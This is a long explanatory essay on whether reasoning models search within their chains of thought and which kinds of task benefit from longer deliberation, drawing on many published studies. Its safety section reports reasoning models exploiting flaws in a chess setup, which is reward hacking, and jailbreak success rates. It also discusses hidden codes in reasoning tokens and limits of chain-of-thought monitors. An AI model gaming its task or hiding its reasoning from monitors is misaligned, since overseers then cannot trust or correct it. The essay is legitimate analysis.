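$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$$

It then wrote "Wait, wait", announced an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation.

There was good reason to go back, because squaring can add false solutions. The new equation has no $x^3$ term, so its four solutions add up to 0, which would be a tempting wrong answer. It factors into

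$$(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0$$

and only one of the four solutions also satisfies the original equation:

$$x = \frac{\sqrt{4a - 3} - 1}{2}$$

For $a$ = 3, this gives $x$ = 1, and indeed √(3 − √4) = 1.

The passage DeepSeek published meets some of the requirements for a search. The model returned to an earlier state and proposed to re-examine its work. But its second attempt began by squaring both sides, just like the first, and the passage ends before any real alternative appears. It shows the model rechecking a calculation more clearly than choosing between methods.

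A comparison on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024 is more informative. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used, but hardly raised GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek attributes this to the independence of the samples. But the two models differ in much more than the length of their reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of revision.

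R1's chains also leave possibilities unexplored. On AIME 2024, a single chain solved 79.8% of the problems, a majority vote across chains raised this to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 chains was correct on 90.0%. DeepSeek acknowledges that a chain can sometimes get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. A systematic search would eventually leave that line and try the others.

### Teaching a model to search in text

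The clearest evidence that a language model can search within one text comes from a model trained to do so. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 12 simple search programs for Countdown and ran them on 500,000 four-number problems. They recorded every attempt as text, including the dead ends, and about 57% of these records ended in a solution. They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the records, and an identical model on the shortest correct solution to each problem.

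The model trained on messy searches solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained only on correct solutions. The search-trained model did better even though it had seen fewer correct solutions, 285,000 instead of 500,000. It also had to do its own arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers, whereas the search programs had this done for them, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

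The scoring favoured the searching model, because an attempt counted as correct if a valid solution appeared anywhere in the text. That model could try many combinations within its limit of 4,096 tokens, while the other gave only one. The result therefore shows that being able to try again helps, but not that the model searches better than a program. At this stage it did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from.

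The model did not simply copy one of the search programs. The states it visited overlapped with those of any single program by at most 0.57, where 1 means complete overlap. After further training that rewarded correct solutions, the models solved 36% of the problems that the search programs had failed.

By the definition used here, this model searches, but its text shows only part of the search. Gandhi and colleagues had the programs write down the current state, each return to an earlier state and each check against the goal. They left out the scores that determined which states looked promising, so that the model would have to learn its own way of judging them. A reader can see which options the model tried, but not why it tried them in that order.

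Most models are never trained on such records, so the next question is whether reward alone produces the same behaviors. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models of about 3 billion parameters on Countdown. Both started with low scores. After 250 steps, Alibaba's Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Meta's Llama about 30%.

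The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the models' text: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the training began. To find out whether this explained the difference, they first trained Llama on examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, and then repeated the reinforcement learning:

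| Examples given to Llama before reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty chain of thought, or meaningless filler of equal length | About 30–35% |
| Chains that show the habits and reach correct answers | As good as Qwen or better |
| Chains that show the habits but reach wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |

The filler condition matters most because it gave Llama just as many extra tokens, and so as many extra forward passes, but no benefit. Llama needed behaviors such as backtracking before it could make good use of a longer chain. The result also fits the pass@k studies, since reinforcement learning strengthened behaviors a model already had and did little for a model that lacked them.

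When the examples showed all four habits, training made checking and backtracking more common but setting subgoals and working backwards less common. Qwen at first checked its attempts with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it went through one candidate after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures, so the text still included the alternatives but left out much of the evaluation.

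Training a model to backtrack can improve its answers even when it isn't allowed to backtrack. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trained small Llama models to write a special marker when a line of work on a Countdown problem was failing. These models did considerably better than ones with ordinary fine-tuning even when the researchers turned backtracking off at answering time, and allowing one step back improved the results further. The researchers suggest that learning when to write the marker taught the models to judge partial solutions. If so, training had already built some of the benefit of search into the weights.

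### Traces that have nothing to do with the problem

All this evidence assumes that the written steps contribute to the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Kambhampati, 2025) tested that assumption by training transformers from scratch on solutions and traces, which are written records of a solver's steps. A formal solver could check every step and the solution. These models did significantly better than models trained on solutions alone. But even when trained only on correct traces, a model could write an invalid trace and still reach a correct solution.

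*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes experiments with mazes and traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm. Some models learned from correct traces, and others from corrupted ones, swapped so that the steps had no relation to the problem at hand. The models with corrupted traces did about as well as the others, and better on problems unlike those in training. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and corrupted traces. The paper suggests that a consistent pattern may matter more than the meaning of the steps.

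This seems to conflict with the Countdown experiment, in which meaningless filler did not help. One possible explanation is that a swapped trace, unlike filler, still has the varied vocabulary and regular form of a search. A model trained on swapped traces might use the extra forward passes for calculations that the words don't reflect. Neither study tested this directly.

The result is a strong objection to the common inference that a text which looks like a search must record the search that produced the answer. It is weaker evidence about commercial reasoning models, because the experiments used models trained from scratch to imitate a fixed format, while R1 learned which chains to write from its own successes and failures. However, Wen and colleagues based their argument on a link between sound chains and correct answers, and that link did not hold in the experiments with swapped traces.

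### How far ahead a model plans

If the written reasoning did not affect the answer, the network's internal activity might already encode the answer before the writing starts. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this with probes, small networks trained to predict what a model will write from its internal activity at a given token. They tried to predict the next tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer on 12 kinds of task, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with GRPO.

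In the Parity task, the model decides whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy for the final answer stayed near 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then exceeded 90%. In another task, the model decides whether two points lie on the same loop of links, and the probe could read the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop. Without written steps, the models' answers on both tasks were close to chance. On easier tasks, the models' internal activity gave a rough indication of the answer early on, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching rather than a worked-out plan.

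On Parity, then, the model seems to use the written steps to compute its answer. But counting digits involves no alternatives, so it is not a search. The late appearance of the answer is not evidence against search, because the result of a search isn't known in advance. The probes do make it unlikely that a complete plan exists before the chain begins.

Xu and colleagues also found that most tokens in a chain are confident, routine continuations. When they estimated a chain's reliability from a few critical positions instead of averaging over all its tokens, the estimates improved by up to 6 percentage points. This would fit a chain that is mostly calculation, with a few real choices.

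Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that models plan short-sightedly because a prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would produce itself. In their account, the model's early predictions of what should follow are therefore uncertain and based on general expectations. As its own text accumulates, its plan shifts and then settles.

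The researchers tested two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one experiment, each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of British adults, and they measured how well the model's internal activity predicted numbers it had not yet written. Predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens they improved as the sequence went on. By the end, the activity explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later numbers and close to 100% in Qwen's. The models always output their most likely token, so the sequences may also have settled into repetitive patterns, which would be easy to predict without much planning.

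In the other experiment, each model saw 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the series. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When the researchers gave it 64 of its own numbers as examples instead, its first number averaged 9.4. Qwen's error was much smaller, with averages of 8.5 on the original examples and 10.2 on its own numbers. For some other true averages, there was no clear improvement. The tasks involve no reasoning, so they provide little direct evidence about R1. If the effect carries over, a model that must answer in its first few tokens answers when its plan is least reliable.

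A network can also plan without writing any text. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead during a single forward pass, and Yan and colleagues cite this as a sign that such planning may arise generally in models trained on sequences. A full search would also compare several lines of play, but the result shows that an immediate answer can depend on a calculation about future moves. A network that writes no steps is therefore not necessarily just recalling a response, though its fixed number of layers still limits how far ahead it can calculate.

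### Why it matters for safety

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge contrasts the two kinds of optimization with safety in mind. He argues that a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart arbitrarily from its past behaviour. It chooses whatever scores best, so its safety depends entirely on the objective. An amortized system generalises from training data, and he expects it to stay close to its past behaviour. If unsafe behaviour is rare in the data, more computation should make such a system safer, because it will model the data more accurately. The main remaining risk is that it generalises wrongly.

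Even before reasoning models, he regarded chain-of-thought prompting as a very basic form of direct optimization. He also considered whether training an amortized system could produce a direct optimizer inside it, which safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer. He thought this would be difficult within a single forward pass, because the pass has a fixed length and cannot loop. It could happen more easily across many passes, with the written tokens carrying information from one to the next, possibly in a hidden code.

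Several readers thought Millidge had drawn the distinction too sharply. One objected that any system can be described as modelling a distribution, so fitting that description does not make a system harmless. This reader thought Millidge had mistaken the limits of current networks for a property of the whole approach, and that developers would build systems that optimize more directly because those are more useful. Another doubted that anyone knows what a direct optimizer requires, since the space of possible feed-forward networks is very large. The chess network gives that doubt some support. A third replied that a system can appear to pursue a goal without running any search, because training has selected habits that happen to achieve it.

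The commenter who noted that extra computation can produce more training data also warned that the new data will include undesirable solutions that a direct optimizer would have found. The amortized system will learn these solutions unless someone removes them, which could be as hard as controlling the search itself. Other readers noted that people can build a search program around an amortized model, as with the early agent program AutoGPT.

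One reply mentioned a difference that is easier to measure. Developers can use a learned reward model either to filter many sampled answers, which is direct, or to train the model that writes the answers by reinforcement learning, which is amortized. Both methods eventually exploit errors in the reward model, but research found that the damage grows according to a different formula for each. The distinction has observable consequences, though less dramatic than the ones Millidge describes.

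Reasoning models fall partly under amortization and partly under search. Reinforcement learning teaches the model which step to write next, so each choice is amortized. But over thousands of tokens, those choices can add up to a search that reaches solutions unlike any in the training data. Whether this makes a model less safe is partly an empirical question.

OpenAI found the opposite for requests designed to get harmful answers. On its challenging set of such prompts, the share of safe responses was 0.934 for o1-preview and 0.714 for GPT-4o. o1-preview also complied slightly more often with harmless requests that look suspicious (0.930 compared with 0.910), so it did not achieve this by refusing everything. OpenAI had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, so the result combines the effects of deliberation and safety training.

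DeepSeek's tests show how much depends on that training. They used 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, and then combined the questions with jailbreaks, instructions that try to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o judged the responses:

| Model | Unsafe responses, plain questions | Unsafe responses, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
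| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |

The reasoning model was the safer one in OpenAI's pair but the less safe one in DeepSeek's, which shares a base model, and it was much less safe with jailbreaks. The figures for OpenAI's models include the effect of any outside filters the company uses, while the figures for DeepSeek's models were measured without filters. With DeepSeek's own filter, R1's rates fell to 8.5% and 4.3%.

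Some of the unsafe content was in the reasoning. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 58.0% for safety when the evaluation covered only its final answers, and 35.0% when it also covered the chain of thought. V3 scored 67.0%. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 did especially badly on requests involving copyright, such as writing out song lyrics.

These tests measure whether a model helps people do harm, whereas Millidge was concerned with systems that find unexpected ways to reach a goal. A chess experiment comes closer to that concern. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that reasoning models told to beat a chess program exploited flaws in the setup more readily than ordinary language models did. OpenAI also mentions reward hacking in its safety tests of o1. A system that searches for any way to win could be expected to behave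 like this. But reinforcement learning rewards results regardless of how a model gets them, so the models may have learned to exploit flaws during training instead of discovering the exploit through search.

If a model searches in its chain of thought, people can read which options it considered before it acted. OpenAI's plan to monitor the chains assumes that they are legible and faithful to the model's actual reasoning. A monitor that reads only the text would miss the look-ahead in the chess network and could not learn from the corrupted traces how the model reached its solution.

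## Which questions gain from deliberation

If a single forward pass is too short for some problems, deliberation should help most where a solution takes many dependent steps, and hardly at all where the model only has to recall a fact. Noam Brown draws a similar contrast between solving a Sudoku and naming the capital of Bhutan. Results by type of task broadly fit this expectation. But developers have concentrated their reasoning training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the training could have produced the same pattern.

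### Scores by subject

DeepSeek built R1 and its ordinary model, V3, from the same base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* compares them on about twenty tests. The last column below gives the share of V3's errors that R1 avoided, because a two-point gain means more at a score of 90% than at 30%.

| Test | What it asks for | V3 | R1 | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 67% fewer |
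| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% | 47% fewer |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 30% fewer |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 88.5% | 90.8% | 20% fewer |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 12% fewer |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% | 7% fewer |
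| IF-Eval | Following instructions about format | 86.1% | 83.3% | 20% more |

Mathematics and contest programming gained the most, and factual recall gained little, as the argument from depth would suggest. Software repair does not fit that argument. R1 made only 12% fewer errors than V3, although fixing a fault in a large program usually takes many steps. DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing a repair takes a long time, which slows the training. The differences in gains therefore partly reflect which tasks DeepSeek trained on most.

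Training also matters a great deal for following instructions. R1-Zero reasons at length but had no training in following detailed instructions, and it scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval. On a Chinese set of short factual questions, R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%. An intermediate version of R1 scored 66.9% just before the last round of reinforcement learning, so that round, rather than reasoning first, probably caused most of the loss.

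DeepSeek was surprised that R1 also improved on MMLU's humanities and social science questions, which seldom require calculation. The company suggests that a long chain of thought may help the model understand the question, but did not test this explanation.

V3 writes out short steps too, so none of these figures shows how well a model does when it answers immediately.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o and o1 have the same weakness, but they include a breakdown of GPQA Diamond by subject:

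| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% fewer |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% fewer |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% fewer |

o1 improved on GPT-4o much more in physics than in biology. GPT-4o had almost the same score in both, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. It may be because physics questions tend to need more calculation. The biology figure is the least certain, since only about a tenth of the questions are in biology.

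On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1 scored 90.8%. An early version of o1, o1-preview, scored higher than both, at 92.3%, although it was well behind o1 in mathematics. Small differences on this test are therefore a poor guide to reasoning ability.

OpenAI also had people compare anonymous responses from GPT-4o and o1-preview to difficult open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Such preferences depend on more than reasoning. R1-Zero also reasons at length, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.7%, compared with 70.0% for V3.

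### Where short steps help

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared answers given after written reasoning steps with immediate answers. For the immediate answers, they told models to answer at once and checked that the answer appeared early in the output. The study came out in the same month as o1 and covers short, prompted chains of thought, not the long ones that models like o1 are trained to produce.

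They first searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared answering with and without written steps, containing 1,218 comparisons in all. Written steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, average accuracy was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

They then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Scores rose by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but hardly at all on questions about common sense, language and reading. On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics. It also partly sorts questions by how the model answered them, since a model that writes an equation has already found something to calculate.

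The pattern has exceptions. Across 13 sets of questions about knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit from deliberation. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, where mathematics explains most of the gain. Others were on StrategyQA and MuSR, whose designers wrote questions that take several steps. But MuSiQue, which requires a model to combine several facts, showed no overall benefit, so the number of steps alone does not predict the gain. Sprague and colleagues think the amount of work in each step also matters. Looking up two facts and combining them takes two steps, but neither involves much calculation.

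A further experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The researchers had models write such plans as short programs. They then had the model state the answer immediately, had it work through the program in writing, or ran the program in a Python interpreter.

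Models usually had to work through a plan in writing to do well, and having the plan alone did not account for most of the benefit of written steps. The interpreter did better still in most tests. On these problems, the steps mainly helped models calculate and keep track of intermediate results, so a developer can sometimes replace the deliberation with an ordinary program. This supports the claim about sequential steps more than the claim about search, at least for chains too short to contain much search.

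### Valid in logic, odd in conversation

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning models draw the conclusions that people ordinarily would when these conflict with standard formal logic. For example, someone who hears "you may have cake or fruit" will conclude that she may have cake, but standard formal logic does not allow this inference. It also allows some inferences that sound absurd, such as the step from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie".

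One study collected 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference, and asked models whether the conclusion followed. Reasoning models did almost perfectly on the patterns where everyday judgment and formal logic agree, but matched everyday judgment much less often where the two conflict. One such conflicting pattern goes from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". This inference is valid in formal logic because a conditional with a false first part counts as true, and the reasoning models almost always accepted it. Instruction-tuned models that wrote short steps often came closer to everyday judgment, even when they shared a base model with the reasoning model.

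Both pairs of models described as sharing a base are imperfect comparisons. In one pair, the instruction-tuned Olmo model often avoided a decision by answering "undetermined", in up to 95% of cases. In the other, the researchers give the Qwen reasoning model's size as 80 billion parameters in one place and 30 billion in another, so it is unclear whether it had the same base as its 30-billion-parameter partner.

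The reasoning models' low scores reflect the standard they applied rather than a logical mistake. In a published example, the Qwen model correctly translates the problem into formal logic and derives the answer "yes". The question was only whether the conclusion follows, and a formal reading of "follows" is reasonable.

To see whether instructions could change the standard, Ozeki and colleagues measured a "formalist bias" on the conflicting problems:

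$$\text{bias} = \text{share of formal answers} - \text{share of everyday answers}$$

A model that always follows formal logic scores +1, and one that always follows everyday judgment scores −1. When the prompt asked for everyday reasoning, every model moved in that direction, but none went below about −0.65, and OpenAI's two open-weight models stayed close to zero. The models followed requests for formal reasoning much more closely. This lean toward formal logic seems to come from training on mathematics and similar subjects, though the researchers did not vary the training to test this. Both kinds of model wrote out their reasoning in the relevant comparisons, so the results do not show that answering immediately would be better.

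### When the puzzles get longer

Most tests mix questions of different difficulty, which makes it hard to see how the value of deliberation changes as problems get larger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used puzzles whose size can be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper compared R1 with V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off.

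The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at a higher difficulty. The researchers concluded that both kinds face the same fundamental limits.

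The argument from depth predicts the result in the middle range. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberation, because the answer to such a puzzle is a list of moves. Even a model that starts answering immediately can use the moves it has already written to keep track of where it is. That record may be enough for it to solve a small puzzle.

The collapse is harder to interpret. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. Suppose that a model knows the right method, gets each move right 99.9% of the time, never corrects a mistake, and needs ten tokens to write a move:

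| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |

The imaginary model is equally good at every size, yet its score falls from almost perfect to almost zero. By 12 disks, the answer alone would also exceed the 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek allowed R1 in its tests. A longer chain of thought cannot prevent this in general, because each extra disk doubles the length of the answer.

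A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised related objections. (Its human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) It argues that the automatic scoring confused limits on output with limits on reasoning, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. River-crossing puzzles can easily be unsolvable. In the classic jealous-couples version, for example, a three-person boat can get five couples across but not six.

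The reply also objects to measuring difficulty by the length of the solution. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one, so the puzzle mainly tests whether a model can carry out a long calculation. A river crossing may take far fewer moves, but it mainly tests whether the model can search, because the player has to find a sequence that never breaks the rules about who can be left with whom. The reply recommends accepting other forms of solution, which could include a program that prints the moves.

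These objections undermine the claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning, but they do not show that the models would have solved the solvable puzzles with more room to write. Someone who needs the moves has little use for a model that can describe the method but makes a mistake carrying it out. The collapse is therefore still evidence that long written calculations were unreliable in the models of early 2025.

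### Thinking too long, or about the wrong question

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details that distracted some of the models.

When R1 worked on problems from the 2024 competitions one at a time, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a limit on the total reasoning tokens for each exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth, answer in any order and skip questions.

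Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for three questions. The first is worth 5 points and takes 8,000 tokens, and the other two are worth 10 points each and take 5,000 tokens each. A model that answers in order solves the first question, runs out of tokens on the second and scores 5. A model that skips the first question scores 20. Real models don't have the token counts in advance, but they do have the point values, and they can give up on a question that is taking too long.

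The researchers divided each chain of thought approximately by question and measured how strongly a question's share of the tokens correlated with its position, difficulty and points. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 or +1 means a perfect one.

| Correlation of tokens used with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
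| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used less and less of the budget on later ones. They almost entirely ignored how many points each question was worth. They used more tokens on harder questions, but this relationship weakened as the exams got longer, which suggests that they kept going because they were stuck, not because they had planned to use more tokens on those questions. In exams with 20 questions, the five smaller models that the researchers ran themselves made a serious attempt at only 40% of the questions on average. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a more recent model, attempted 23%.

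Models told to plan their use of the budget spread their tokens more evenly, but still did not direct them to the questions worth the most points. The same pattern appeared when the models predicted the output of computer programs.

The training probably explains much of this. The reinforcement learning behind R1 rewards the answer to one question at a time, so it never teaches a model to abandon one question for the sake of another. The models in these exams could reason about each question, but they judged poorly which questions would gain from more reasoning. That weakness doesn't show up in scores on separate questions that each have their own generous limit.

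### Questions without an answer key

Many questions are about what to do, such as how to run a study, whether to accept an offer, or which shares to buy. No program can check the answers when the model gives them, so developers lack a reliable reward for training and researchers lack a reliable score for testing. DeepSeek had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it had people create examples for the model to imitate and used little reinforcement learning. If reasoning models show only small gains on questions about what to do, deliberation may help little with such questions, the models may lack suitable training, or the measure may be too imprecise to detect a difference.

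Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, studied research plans. They used a language model to extract a research goal from each of several thousand published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. Other models then wrote plans for these goals, and a panel of three language models judged how many of the requirements each plan met. On goals from recent papers in eight fields, from physics to economics, the average scores were:

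| Model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned, then trained on medical research plans | 31.8% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 49.6% |

Reasoning made almost no difference within either pair, whereas training on research plans, even from a different field, raised the larger model's score by 4.5 points. GPT-5-Thinking wrote much better plans, but it differs from the Qwen models in so many ways that its lead is weak evidence about the effect of deliberation. It was also one of the three judges, although excluding its judgments did not change the overall trends.

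Goel and colleagues suspect that Qwen's reasoning models had learned to think about mathematics and programming, and could not make use of the extra tokens on research plans. If so, training them on research plans should have helped. They tried this with the 4-billion-parameter pair, rewarding plans that met more requirements, but the two models still performed very similarly, even though the reasoning model took twice as long to train.

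That is evidence against the idea that only suitable training was missing, but the training was short and its reward imperfect. A 30-billion-parameter model graded its own plans during training. After about 120 steps, its grades kept rising, but a stronger judge's grades showed no further overall improvement. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with a reward that was much harder to exploit. Goel and colleagues still expect reasoning to help with research plans, perhaps at a larger scale.

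The measure is also flawed. When the researchers asked machine learning experts to compare plans, the majority verdict of the judges matched that of the experts only somewhat more often than chance (a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Averages over hundreds of plans are more reliable, but they could still miss improvements that the judges don't notice. Both kinds of model also wrote plans of up to 750 words, so even the instruction-tuned models had room to work out some details as they wrote. Nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. Preference tests of advice, such as OpenAI's comparison of open-ended responses, have the same limitation, because they measure whether people like an answer and not what happens if they follow it.

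Trading has a measurable outcome. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek rank 100 American shares on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked shares and bet against the ten lowest. The models received price and volume data, news, or news with the company names removed. Each model did the task with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for Google's model) and again with reasoning set to low. The models had to answer with a list of scores, so they could not easily write out their working in the reply. This makes the study a better test of immediate answers than most.

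None of the nine comparisons showed a clear benefit after trading costs, but none ruled one out. Compared with not reasoning, low reasoning added an estimated 6.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day for DeepSeek's model with price data, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.2 to +19.6. Added up over the year, that interval runs from a loss of 17% of the capital to a gain of 47%.

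Chen and Wang decided in advance that a gain of 0.25 basis points a day would be worth having. If the results kept varying as they did in 2024, measuring even the most precisely estimated of the nine effects to within 0.25 basis points would take about 300 years of trading. With a single year of data, researchers can detect only very large effects, so they could easily miss a useful improvement.

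The low setting was also a weak test of deliberation for OpenAI's model, which used about 371,000 reasoning tokens in the whole study. If it used none with reasoning off, it averaged roughly 92 reasoning tokens per request at the low setting, and each request covered 25 shares.

DeepSeek's model, which reasoned much more, produced the only clear negative result. On 48 selected dates, with three runs each and company names removed from the news, low reasoning reduced returns by 9.0 basis points a day (95% interval from −16.2 to −1.8). Over the full year, the estimate for the same model and type of news was an inconclusive gain of 1.4 basis points a day. On the selected dates, maximum reasoning did not beat no reasoning for any type of input.

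Thirteen of the 18 simulated portfolios lost money on average, with or without reasoning. Past prices and published news may contain too little information about the following week for any amount of thought to help. In that respect, picking shares would be more like guessing the capital of Bhutan than solving a Sudoku. Chen and Wang cite two other studies that found no main benefit from reasoning in trading, one of which also involved ranking shares.
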